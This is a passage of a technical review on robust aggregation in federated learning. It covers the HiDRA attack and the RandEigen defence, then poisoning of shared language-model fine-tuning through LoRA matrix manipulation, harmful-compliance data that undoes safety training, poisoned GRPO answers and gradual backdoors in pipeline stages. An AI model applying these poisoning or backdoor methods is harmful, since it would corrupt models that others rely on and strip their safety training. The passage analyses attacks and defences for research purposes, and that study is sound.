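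Increasing the block size would also reduce HiDRA's total bias, but only gradually. Blocks of 5,000 would cut it by a factor of 2.2, and Lee and colleagues found that blocks of that size raised the time for one training step from about 35 seconds to 263.

### What HiDRA did to trained models

Choudhary and colleagues trained small image networks with 100 participants, 20 of them hostile, and gave every participant similar data. They used Zhu and colleagues' settings, with a threshold of about 4.5 times the estimated largest variance in a block. At these settings, the attack's formula gives a bias of 0.91σ per block, or about 16σ for the MNIST network and 37σ for the CIFAR-10 network. The bias they measured in the tenth round, for increasing numbers of coordinates, followed the predicted curve almost exactly.

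| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Filtering, full knowledge | No-regret, full knowledge | Filtering, partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62 | not run | 26 |

Accuracy on MNIST fell from 94% to 7%. That is slightly worse than guessing, which one would expect if the attack reversed the average instead of only shortening it. The filters removed none of HiDRA's vectors. They did remove the vectors of earlier attacks, and those attacks did little damage. No-regret was too slow to test on CIFAR-10, where training one model would have taken several days.

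With partial knowledge, the attacker sees only the updates of its own 20 machines. Choudhary and colleagues call the resulting loss relatively small, which is true for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not for CIFAR-10, where the attack lost more than half its effect. The attacker has to estimate the direction of the honest average from those 20 noisy updates, and for the CIFAR-10 network that direction has 1.7 million entries.

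The bias is roughly proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so an attacker with a quarter as many machines still causes about half the bias. When 5% of the machines were attackers, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by 74 points. This was more than with 20%, though in both cases the model was about as accurate as guessing. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was less sensitive, falling by just over 20 points with 10% attackers, and most of the damage appeared as their share rose from 10% to 20%. At the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for vector attacks on a large phone app, HiDRA's bias would be about a fortieth of its value at 20%.

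The conference reviewers pointed out that the tests used only one type of network and that the paper offered no defence. Choudhary and colleagues say that HiDRA isn't meant to be stealthy. All the hostile participants send the same vector, so a server that looked for this pattern could detect the attack.

The reviewers also asked about DnC, the filter that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had proposed in 2021. DnC computes the direction of largest variance only once. Choudhary and colleagues replied with a different attack. One hostile participant sends a vector extremely far out in one direction, and the others send vectors a fiftieth as far out in a perpendicular direction. DnC finds the first direction and removes the lone vector, but it keeps the other hostile vectors because they look ordinary in that direction. In a test on 1,000 coordinates of real CIFAR-10 gradients, the bias grew as large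 as the attacker wanted. Strong rules avoid this by recomputing the direction after each removal.

### Whether the obstacle is fundamental

HiDRA works because servers use blocks to avoid finding the direction of largest variance, which seems to take too much computation. Choudhary and colleagues argue that no strong rule can avoid that much computation. Their argument is a *reduction*, a recipe that would turn any fast strong rule into a fast way to find that direction.

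The recipe applies to a specially constructed set of vectors. Most are honest and contain independent noise with an average of zero and a variance of 1 in each coordinate, so they have a length of about $\sqrt d$. The hostile vectors have about the same length, so their length doesn't give them away. Half of them point in a direction $b_1$ and half in a direction $b_2$ at right angles to it. The variance is largest along the line between the two hostile groups, $b_1-b_2$. Someone who has a strong rule but doesn't know $b_1$ or $b_2$ can find this direction in four steps:

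1. Compute the plain average, which the hostile vectors pull towards $b_1+b_2$.
2. Run the strong rule, which returns a vector close to zero, and subtract it from the plain average.
3. Measure how far each vector extends along this difference. The hostile vectors extend much farther than the honest ones, which identifies them.
4. Pick one hostile vector and find another at right angles to it. Scale both to length 1 and subtract one from the other.

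Apart from running the rule, the recipe takes about $nd$ operations, no more than reading the vectors takes. So if a strong rule were much faster than every method for finding the direction of largest variance, the recipe would give a faster way to find that direction for these sets.

The reduction supports the conclusion only if finding the direction is slow. In the first version of the paper, posted in December 2023, Choudhary and colleagues wrote that the fastest known method takes about $d^3$ operations, or $3\times10^{16}$ for a network of 320,000 parameters. In the published version, they changed this to $n^2d$ or $d^3$, whichever is smaller. With 100 participants, $n^2d$ is only 3.2 billion operations, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds.

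A standard piece of linear algebra shows how to reach that figure. Let $X$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the contributions minus their average. The covariance matrix is $X^\top X/n$, with $d^2$ entries. The matrix $XX^\top/n$ contains the inner product of every pair of rows and has only $n^2$ entries. If $u$ is an eigenvector of the small matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}X^\top X\,(X^\top u)=X^\top\Big(\frac1n XX^\top u\Big)=\lambda\,(X^\top u),$$

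so $X^\top u$ is an eigenvector of the large matrix with the same eigenvalue. The server can find the top eigenvector of a 100-by-100 matrix and convert it into the direction of largest variance among vectors of 320,000 coordinates. It needs to compute the inner products only once, because it can obtain the matrix for any new set of weights from the old one. Krum needs the same inner products to calculate its distances.

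The server therefore never needed blocks for a federation of this size. By a rough count, using them takes about 100 times as much arithmetic, because the server must analyse a separate large matrix for each block of 1,000 coordinates.

When $n$ is also large, as when a company filters the gradients of thousands of examples, the server can use *power iteration*. It starts with a random vector and multiplies it repeatedly by the covariance matrix, which stretches the vector most in the direction of largest variance. In the two-parameter example, the covariance matrix has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 elsewhere. Starting from (1, 0), three multiplications give (2.5, 1.5), (8.5, 7.5) and (32.5, 31.5), which is close to the rising diagonal. The server doesn't need to store the covariance matrix, because it can multiply by $X$ and then by $X^\top$ instead, so each step takes about $2nd$ operations.

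Power iteration is slow if the two largest variances are nearly equal. But in the sets that the reduction uses, the second largest variance is only about $1-\varepsilon$ times the largest. With 20% attackers, 60 steps shrink the unwanted part of the vector by a factor of more than 600,000. Power iteration is therefore fast even on the sets built to demonstrate the obstacle.

Theorists had also found much faster strong rules years earlier. Cheng (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, presented the first whose running time is proportional to $nd$, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor depending on $\varepsilon$. Its error is within a constant of the best possible. In their 2019 survey, Diakonikolas and Kane describe another rule, based on the filter, that runs in about $nd$ time. Choudhary and colleagues object that the first method relies on semidefinite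 programming, an optimisation technique for which they know of no solver fast enough at this size. They put its running time at $nd/\varepsilon^6$, which at 10% attackers is a million times $nd$. They say that the analysis of the second requires extra information about the number of corrupted directions. These are reasonable objections to using the methods in practice, but they concern particular algorithms and don't show that every strong rule must be slow.

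### RandEigen

Two of HiDRA's three designers, Kolluri and Saxena, helped to design a defence against it. Lee and colleagues presented this rule, *RandEigen*, in October 2025. It keeps the basic idea of the filter but works on the whole vector and needs no threshold:

1. Multiply each contribution by a random matrix to shorten it to about $100\ln d$ numbers. For 320,000 parameters that is about 1,270. Random projection of this kind approximately preserves the distances between vectors.
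2. Use power iteration to estimate the largest variance of the shortened vectors and its direction.
3. Remove each vector with a probability proportional to its distance from the average along that direction. The farthest vector always goes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest variance changes by no more than 0.001% from one round to the next. Then average the original, full-length versions of the vectors that remain.

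The server also stops after $2\varepsilon n$ rounds, or when no more than $(1-5\varepsilon)n$ vectors are left.

The stopping rule assumes that removing hostile vectors lowers the largest variance, which levels off once only the scatter among honest vectors remains. An operator doesn't need clean examples to estimate the honest variance, and an attacker has no fixed threshold to stay just below.

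Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen against HiDRA with attackers making up 20% of the participants. They used 100 participants to train image networks and 20 to adapt BERT, a 2018 language model with over 100 million parameters, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

| Test accuracy (%) | RandEigen, no attack | RandEigen, HiDRA | Block filtering, HiDRA | Plain average, HiDRA |
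|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5 | 93.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1 | 76.8 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Film reviews (BERT) | 92.5 | 92.7 | 43.7 | 44.8 |

Block filtering did no better than the plain average on the first and last tasks and barely better on the second. RandEigen kept nearly all of the accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute this to RandEigen using neither blocks nor a threshold, but they didn't test either change alone. A filter that checked whole vectors but kept the threshold might have stopped HiDRA just as well.

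Against older attacks, RandEigen performed about as well as the block filters. It held the success rate of the split-trigger and model-replacement backdoors to between 3 and 14%. These tests were not very demanding, because the backdoors succeeded only 20 to 35% of the time with no defence, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues had achieved almost 100%. The evidence is stronger for a backdoor in BERT's word embeddings, which always succeeded under the plain average but only 6.6% of the time under RandEigen. The success rate of Bhagoji and colleagues' targeted attack fell from 100% to 10% under RandEigen, compared with 30% under block filtering.

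RandEigen also worked when attackers could only supply data. In tests on MNIST with less than 5% of the examples poisoned, it cut the success rate of gradient matching from 87% to 4.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 points. It cut the success rate of a second attack, aimed at one subgroup of inputs, from 93% to 3.1%. Lee and colleagues say the defence worked because the poisoned examples' gradients were outliers. Their plots of these gradients come from the first training step, before the network had learned anything. Gradient matching usually has to work over a whole training run, so plots from later steps would have been more informative.

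### How fast it is

On the image tasks, RandEigen took 2 to 3 seconds to combine the updates in one step, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for filtering with blocks of 1,000 coordinates. That made it about 15 times as fast, and it was over 300 times as fast as filtering with blocks of about 9,000. The paper's BERT times for the block filters are unlikely to be right, because three of them match the MNIST times to a hundredth of a second even though BERT has about 500 times as many parameters as the MNIST model.

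The comparison leaves out the exact method based on inner products. With 100 participants, randomly projecting their vectors from 320,000 coordinates to 1,270 takes about 40 billion multiplications, while computing all the inner products of the original vectors takes 3.2 billion. The projection saves arithmetic over the exact calculation it replaces only when the server receives well over 1,000 vectors.

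Preserving the geometry of that many vectors is harder. Random projection easily preserves the distances between a fixed list of vectors, but the direction of largest variance can depend on any combination of them. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses random projection to speed up Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median. It keeps the squared length of every such combination within a chosen tolerance, which requires more coordinates as the number of participants grows. For 100 participants, a tolerance of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the paper's formula requires about 193,000 coordinates. That would be a large reduction for a model with billions of parameters, but a small one for a network with 320,000.

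Their condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so RandEigen's much shorter vectors may still be good enough. But RandEigen's own theoretical guarantee is weak. Lee and colleagues show that, for any one vector, the chance that the projection changes its removal probability by more than a ninth is at most $8/d^{0.225}$. This upper bound is 46% for $d = 320{,}000$ parameters.

### What the guarantee is worth

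RandEigen's main theorem covers up to one attacker in twelve and states that the bias is on average at most

$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+2\right)\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the honest standard deviation in the direction of largest variance. The formula doesn't contain $d$, so by definition the rule is strong. But the numbers are large, and they get larger as attackers become rarer:

| Share of attackers | RandEigen's guarantee | Guarantee of a filter with threshold 9σ² |
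|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 116σ | 0.86σ |
| 1% | 903σ | 0.28σ |
| 0.1% | 8,950σ | 0.09σ |

Fewer attackers can't actually do more harm, since some members of a larger group could always behave honestly. The increase comes from the proof, which counts a vector as an outlier only if it lies more than about $2\sqrt{20}\,\sigma/\varepsilon$ from the honest average. With one attacker in twelve, a malicious vector can lie over 100σ from that average and still count as an inlier. Lee and colleagues describe the bound as near-optimal because it is constant for a fixed $\varepsilon$, but it doesn't shrink with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ as the filter's bound does. With 1% attackers, the bound is 903σ, which exceeds the worst case for the coordinate-wise median, about $0.1\sigma\sqrt d$, in any network with fewer than 80 million parameters. The experiments are therefore better evidence for RandEigen than the theorem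 is.

The stopping rule also has a gap. Suppose eight of 100 participants are hostile, a share that the theorem covers. Two of them send a vector of huge length $D$ in one direction, and two send its opposite. The other four all send the same vector, which is 0.09% longer and at right angles to the first direction. The variance is $0.04D^2$ in the first direction and about $0.0385D^2$ in the second, so the server examines the first direction and removes the four vectors that lie along it. It keeps the other four because they have no component in that direction. With 96 vectors left instead of 100, the variance in the second direction rises to $0.04D^2$. The largest variance hasn't changed, so the server stops and averages the remaining vectors. The bias is about $D/24$, and the attacker can make $D$ as large as it likes.

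This example contradicts the theorem for the version of the rule that computes variances exactly. The proof shows that the bias is small in the direction the server has just examined, then assumes the same for every other direction. The trick is much harder to use against the full algorithm, because random projection alters each of the two variances by around 4% in a way the attacker can't predict, and they have to match to within 0.001%. Random projection, which Lee and colleagues introduced for speed, may therefore provide much of the rule's security.

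The rule may also remove too many honest vectors. If honest values follow a bell curve along the chosen direction, one round of removal discards about 30% of them. The limit of $(1-5\varepsilon)n$ is meant to prevent this, but it is zero when 20% of participants are attackers, as in the main experiments. Without an attack, the models lost less than two points of accuracy, perhaps because participants with similar data can replace one another. Discarding most participants' vectors could do more harm when their data differ, as it did under Krum.

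### An attack designed for RandEigen

Lee and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its random choices and can adapt to it. None of the attacks they test uses that knowledge. HiDRA, the only adaptive attack among them, targets the older filters by placing its vectors just below a threshold that RandEigen doesn't have. Its failure shows that RandEigen has fixed the older filters' weakness, but not how RandEigen would fare against an attack designed to beat it. The tests also leave out *A Little Is Enough* and the min-max attack, which keep hostile vectors within the range of honest ones.

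An adaptive attacker could start by keeping the server from examining the hostile direction. If 10% of participants place their vectors at the same point, 3.3σ from the honest average, they add about σ² to the variance in that direction. That is no more than honest participants produce in their most variable direction, so the server may well examine a different one. The resulting bias is 0.33σ, close to the 0.35σ that no rule can exclude. When there are far fewer participants than parameters, σ is large, as it was in the comparison of block and whole-vector filters, and the attacker can repeat the same shift in every round.

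Lee and colleagues also accept that limiting the bias at each step can't stop every attack. They mention a backdoor attack, Drupe, whose poisoned examples produce internal representations that are statistically indistinguishable from those of clean examples. They write that defences of this kind would not stop an attacker who could do the same with gradients.

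## Attacks on shared fine-tuning of language models (2023 onwards)

Groups now jointly train language models with billions of parameters, far more than the BERT model in RandEigen's tests. Participants usually start from a trained model and send only a compact update to it. This gives an attacker a new target, the earlier training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

### Two small matrices in place of a large one

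Fine-tuning rarely changes every weight separately. In *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a participant keeps the original weight matrix fixed, trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and adds their product to it. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. If $A$ has 16 columns and $B$ has 16 rows, the participant sends only 131,072 numbers.

The server then has to combine the pairs. FedIT, a system from 2023, averages all the $A$ matrices, averages all the $B$ matrices, and multiplies the two averages. This differs from averaging the corrections themselves. Suppose two participants send

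$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\; B_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\; B_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average of their products and the product of their averages are

$$\frac{A_1B_1+A_2B_2}{2}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar A\,\bar B=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix has off-diagonal entries that neither participant trained. They come from multiplying one participant's $A$ by the other's $B$.

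Now an attacker joins and sends $A_1$ with $B_2$. Both matrices are exact copies of honest ones, so no check on $A$ alone or $B$ alone can single them out. But their product has a 1 in the top right corner, where both honest products have a 0. With three participants, the server's result becomes

$$\bar A\,\bar B=\begin{pmatrix}0.67\\0.33\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.33&0.67\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.22&0.44\\0.11&0.22\end{pmatrix},$$

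and the attacker's entry is the largest.

### Gradient assembly poisoning

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack on servers that average the matrices separately. Ten participants take part in every round, and two of them are hostile. The hostile ones don't communicate or see anyone else's data. Each first fine-tunes its own copy of the model to give wrong answers to chosen prompts, which produces a target $A$ and $B$. In every round it then sends matrices that pull the two averages towards this target, and it keeps each matrix within the range of honest ones.

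| Model | Word overlap with reference answers (BLEU) | Perplexity | Openly malicious answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0 → 0.7 |
| ChatGLM, 6 billion | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.3 → 5.6 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 1.4 → 6.6 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.4 → 3.7 |
| LLaMA, 33 billion | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 3.1 → 5.1 |

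The attack does real damage, but less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary's main figure, a 14.5% fall in BLEU, matches the drop from 0.83 to 0.71 reported in the text for the 13-billion-parameter model, but the results table shows that model improving. The 833% increase in errors on geography and engineering is a rise from 0.8% to 7.6%. The clearest effect is on perplexity, which rose in all four larger models.

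Dong and colleagues tried three checks, and none worked. A limit on each matrix's distance from the average caught no attackers, and FoolsGold caught 1.2% of them. A check for unusual directions of variation also caught no attackers and wrongly flagged 13.65% of honest updates.

Separate checks do still limit the attack. If the attackers shift the two averages by $a$ and $b$, the server's correction changes by

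$$(\bar A+a)(\bar B+b)-\bar A\bar B=a\bar B+\bar A b+ab.$$

If every hostile matrix must stay within a distance $\tau$ of the honest average, $a$ and $b$ can each be at most $\varepsilon\tau$ long, which bounds the change in each round. But the attackers can repeat the push every round, as in the earlier attacks whose effects accumulate. Dong and colleagues didn't run the same attack on a server that averages the products, so it isn't clear how much of the damage depends on averaging the matrices separately.

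They suggest that servers also check each product $AB$, which takes more computation, but they didn't test this. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, tested a defence that checks the product. The server multiplies each participant's matrices and measures how the result differs from the current shared correction. A small neural network then compares each participant with groups of similar participants and with its own past, and the server gives less weight to participants that don't fit.

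With five honest and two hostile participants, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained under the defence sorted news articles by topic with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 89.2 to 90.2% under Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLTrust. The defence cut the hostile participants' weights in the average to almost zero, whereas FoolsGold also shut out an honest participant for most of the training. The lead is hard to interpret without results for training with no attackers or no defence. The attack tested also limited the change in the product of $A$ and $B$, unlike gradient assembly poisoning. Once the server has set the weights, it still averages $A$ and $B$ separately.

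### Undoing safety training

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), by Ye, Chai and colleagues, describes an attack that makes a shared model less safe without requiring the attacker to design matrices. Hostile participants follow the normal training procedure, using harmful requests paired with answers that comply. They can take these examples from public safety datasets or have another language model write them.

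Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for 100 rounds. Three of the ten participants were hostile, and the server drew three participants per round. The honest participants trained on conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two public collections. The table shows how often the final model responded safely to harmful requests, as judged by another language model. The repair in the last column is extra training after the final round.

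| Honest data, source of harmful examples | No attack (%) | Plain average (%) | Best of six robust rules (%) | Plain average, then repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, public | 66.2 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 84.2 |
| LMSYS-Chat, generated | 66.2 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 83.1 |
| WildChat, public | 43.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 82.1 |
| WildChat, generated | 43.3 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 72.5 |

The model remained about as helpful on ordinary requests. The six rules included Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and DnC. Ye and colleagues attribute the rules' failure to the similarity between the two kinds of training, which both teach the model to answer in detail instead of refusing. When they compared the participants' updates, the hostile ones did not form a separate group.

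The test was also unusually hard for the robust rules. Krum needs at least five vectors to tolerate one attacker, and here it had three. In about 18% of rounds, attackers would have been the majority of the participants drawn, and no rule that uses only the vectors can reliably handle that. But Krum and DnC did little better in runs with 50 and 100 participants, where they improved on the plain average by less than 6 percentage points.

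Repairing the model worked far better. After the last round, the server trained it for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which paired harmful requests with safe responses and ordinary requests with helpful ones. Examples written by a separate language model gave the results in the table. Examples written by the damaged model itself raised the first row to 72.9%, while examples from an existing dataset raised it only to 44.2%. The server must know what kind of behaviour to correct, but it doesn't need to identify the attackers.

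### Training with strangers

Some projects let anyone join over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the largest in *Covenant-72B*. They trained a 72-billion-parameter language model from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed, each with eight or more data-centre graphics processors. The model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023.

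Each participant trains for 30 steps and sends a heavily compressed update. A *validator* chooses up to 20 updates per round, and every participant applies their average. One hostile participant could therefore supply 5% of the updates in a round. Nobody has to approve new members, so the main obstacle for an attacker is the price of the hardware.

The operators check contributions with a system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. The validator applies a small multiple $\beta$ of a participant's update $\Delta$ to the current model $w$ and measures how much the loss falls on a sample of text $D$:

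$$\text{score}=L(w,D)-L(w-\beta\Delta,\,D).$$

The validator can test only a few participants per round, so it keeps a running ranking, which also determines how much cryptocurrency each one earns. Every participant must train on its own assigned text. If an update improves the model no more on that text than on random text, the participant has probably copied someone else's work. The validator also checks that updates arrive on time and that participants' models match the shared one. Rescaling the updates prevents an unusually long one from dominating the average.

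The 2025 paper acknowledges two remaining risks: harmful behaviour that the scores don't detect, and a single bad update that gets through before the participant's ranking falls. Rescaling reduces the second risk. A backdoor is an example of the first, because it needn't raise the loss on ordinary text. An attacker could do the assigned training honestly, add a small change to the update that moves the model towards a backdoor, and still earn a good score.

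### Sharing answers instead of vectors

Other projects share text. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and a program rewards those with the correct final result. An answer with reward $r$ gets the weight

$$\frac{r-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely. When one company runs the whole process, outsiders have no preference labels to corrupt, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out. When untrusted participants write some of the answers, they can put anything they like around a correct result, because every word in an answer gets the same weight.

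If the attacker wrote all the correct answers, and these make up a fraction $p$ of the total, each has a weight of $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Multiplying by $p$ gives their share of the average, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half the answers are correct. At $p=0.2$ it is 80% of the maximum.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) measured such attacks in *Hail to the Thief*, using models of 1.5 billion parameters and one hostile participant in four. Within about 40 steps, the honest participants' models inserted the attacker's chosen phrase into nearly all their answers. Another attack taught the models that 2 + 2 = 5, with a success rate of about 90%. A third made them import the attacker's software library in more than half their programs, and a fourth more than doubled the length of their answers. The attacks also worked on models of 3 billion parameters.

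One defence rejects an answer if any word is not among the shared model's 50 most likely continuations. It stopped the inserted phrase and the library, but not the false sum or the long answers. It also requires all participants to have identical models. The other defence has a 14-billion-parameter model judge every answer. This stopped the same two attacks, and the honest participants' models eventually unlearned the false sum, but their answers still grew longer. The judge also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions from honest participants. None of the attackers tried to fool the defences, so one who did could probably do better.

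### Splitting one model between machines

If a model is too large for one participant's hardware, its layers can be divided among several participants. Each one passes its results to the next, so an attacker can change its own layers directly, without having its changes averaged with the others'.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, gave the attacker control of the second of four stages of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The attacker prepared a backdoored version of that stage in advance and, during training on financial conversations, added a tenth of the difference every 25 steps. With the trigger word in the prompt, safe responses to harmful requests fell from 80% to 6%. The loss on ordinary text hardly changed. Later safety training removed the backdoor if the attacker had added it all at once, but a backdoor added gradually still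 worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. Repair is therefore less reliable against backdoors than Ye and colleagues' results might suggest, since their attackers used no trigger.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted machines between the stages. These machines compare the signals passing through with a running average and ban participants whose signals repeatedly look unusual. With 176 machines training a 4-billion-parameter model, the defence caught 69% of the attackers and kept the loss at 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. In tests on a smaller model, it missed every attacker who reversed gradients or flipped some of their signs, though these attacks did limited damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too weak to detect have little effect on convergence, which is reassuring about untargeted attacks but does not rule out harm from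 backdoors.

### How large the tested models were

Researchers have generally tested attacks on larger models than the defences meant to stop them.

| What the experiment tested | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|
| Open training run, without a planned attack | 72 billion |
| Gradient assembly poisoning and three failed checks | 33 billion |
| Harmful examples, six robust rules and later repair | 7 billion |
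| Checks on signals between stages | 4 billion |
| Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning | 3 billion |
| Defences against poisoned answers | 1.5 billion |
| Weighting participants by their matrix products | 1.2 billion |
| Backdoor in one stage of a divided model | 1 billion |

The attacks shown only on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters may not work equally well on a model of 72 billion. However, size alone is unlikely to prevent them, since Souly and colleagues needed no more poisoned documents to backdoor their larger models than their smaller ones.
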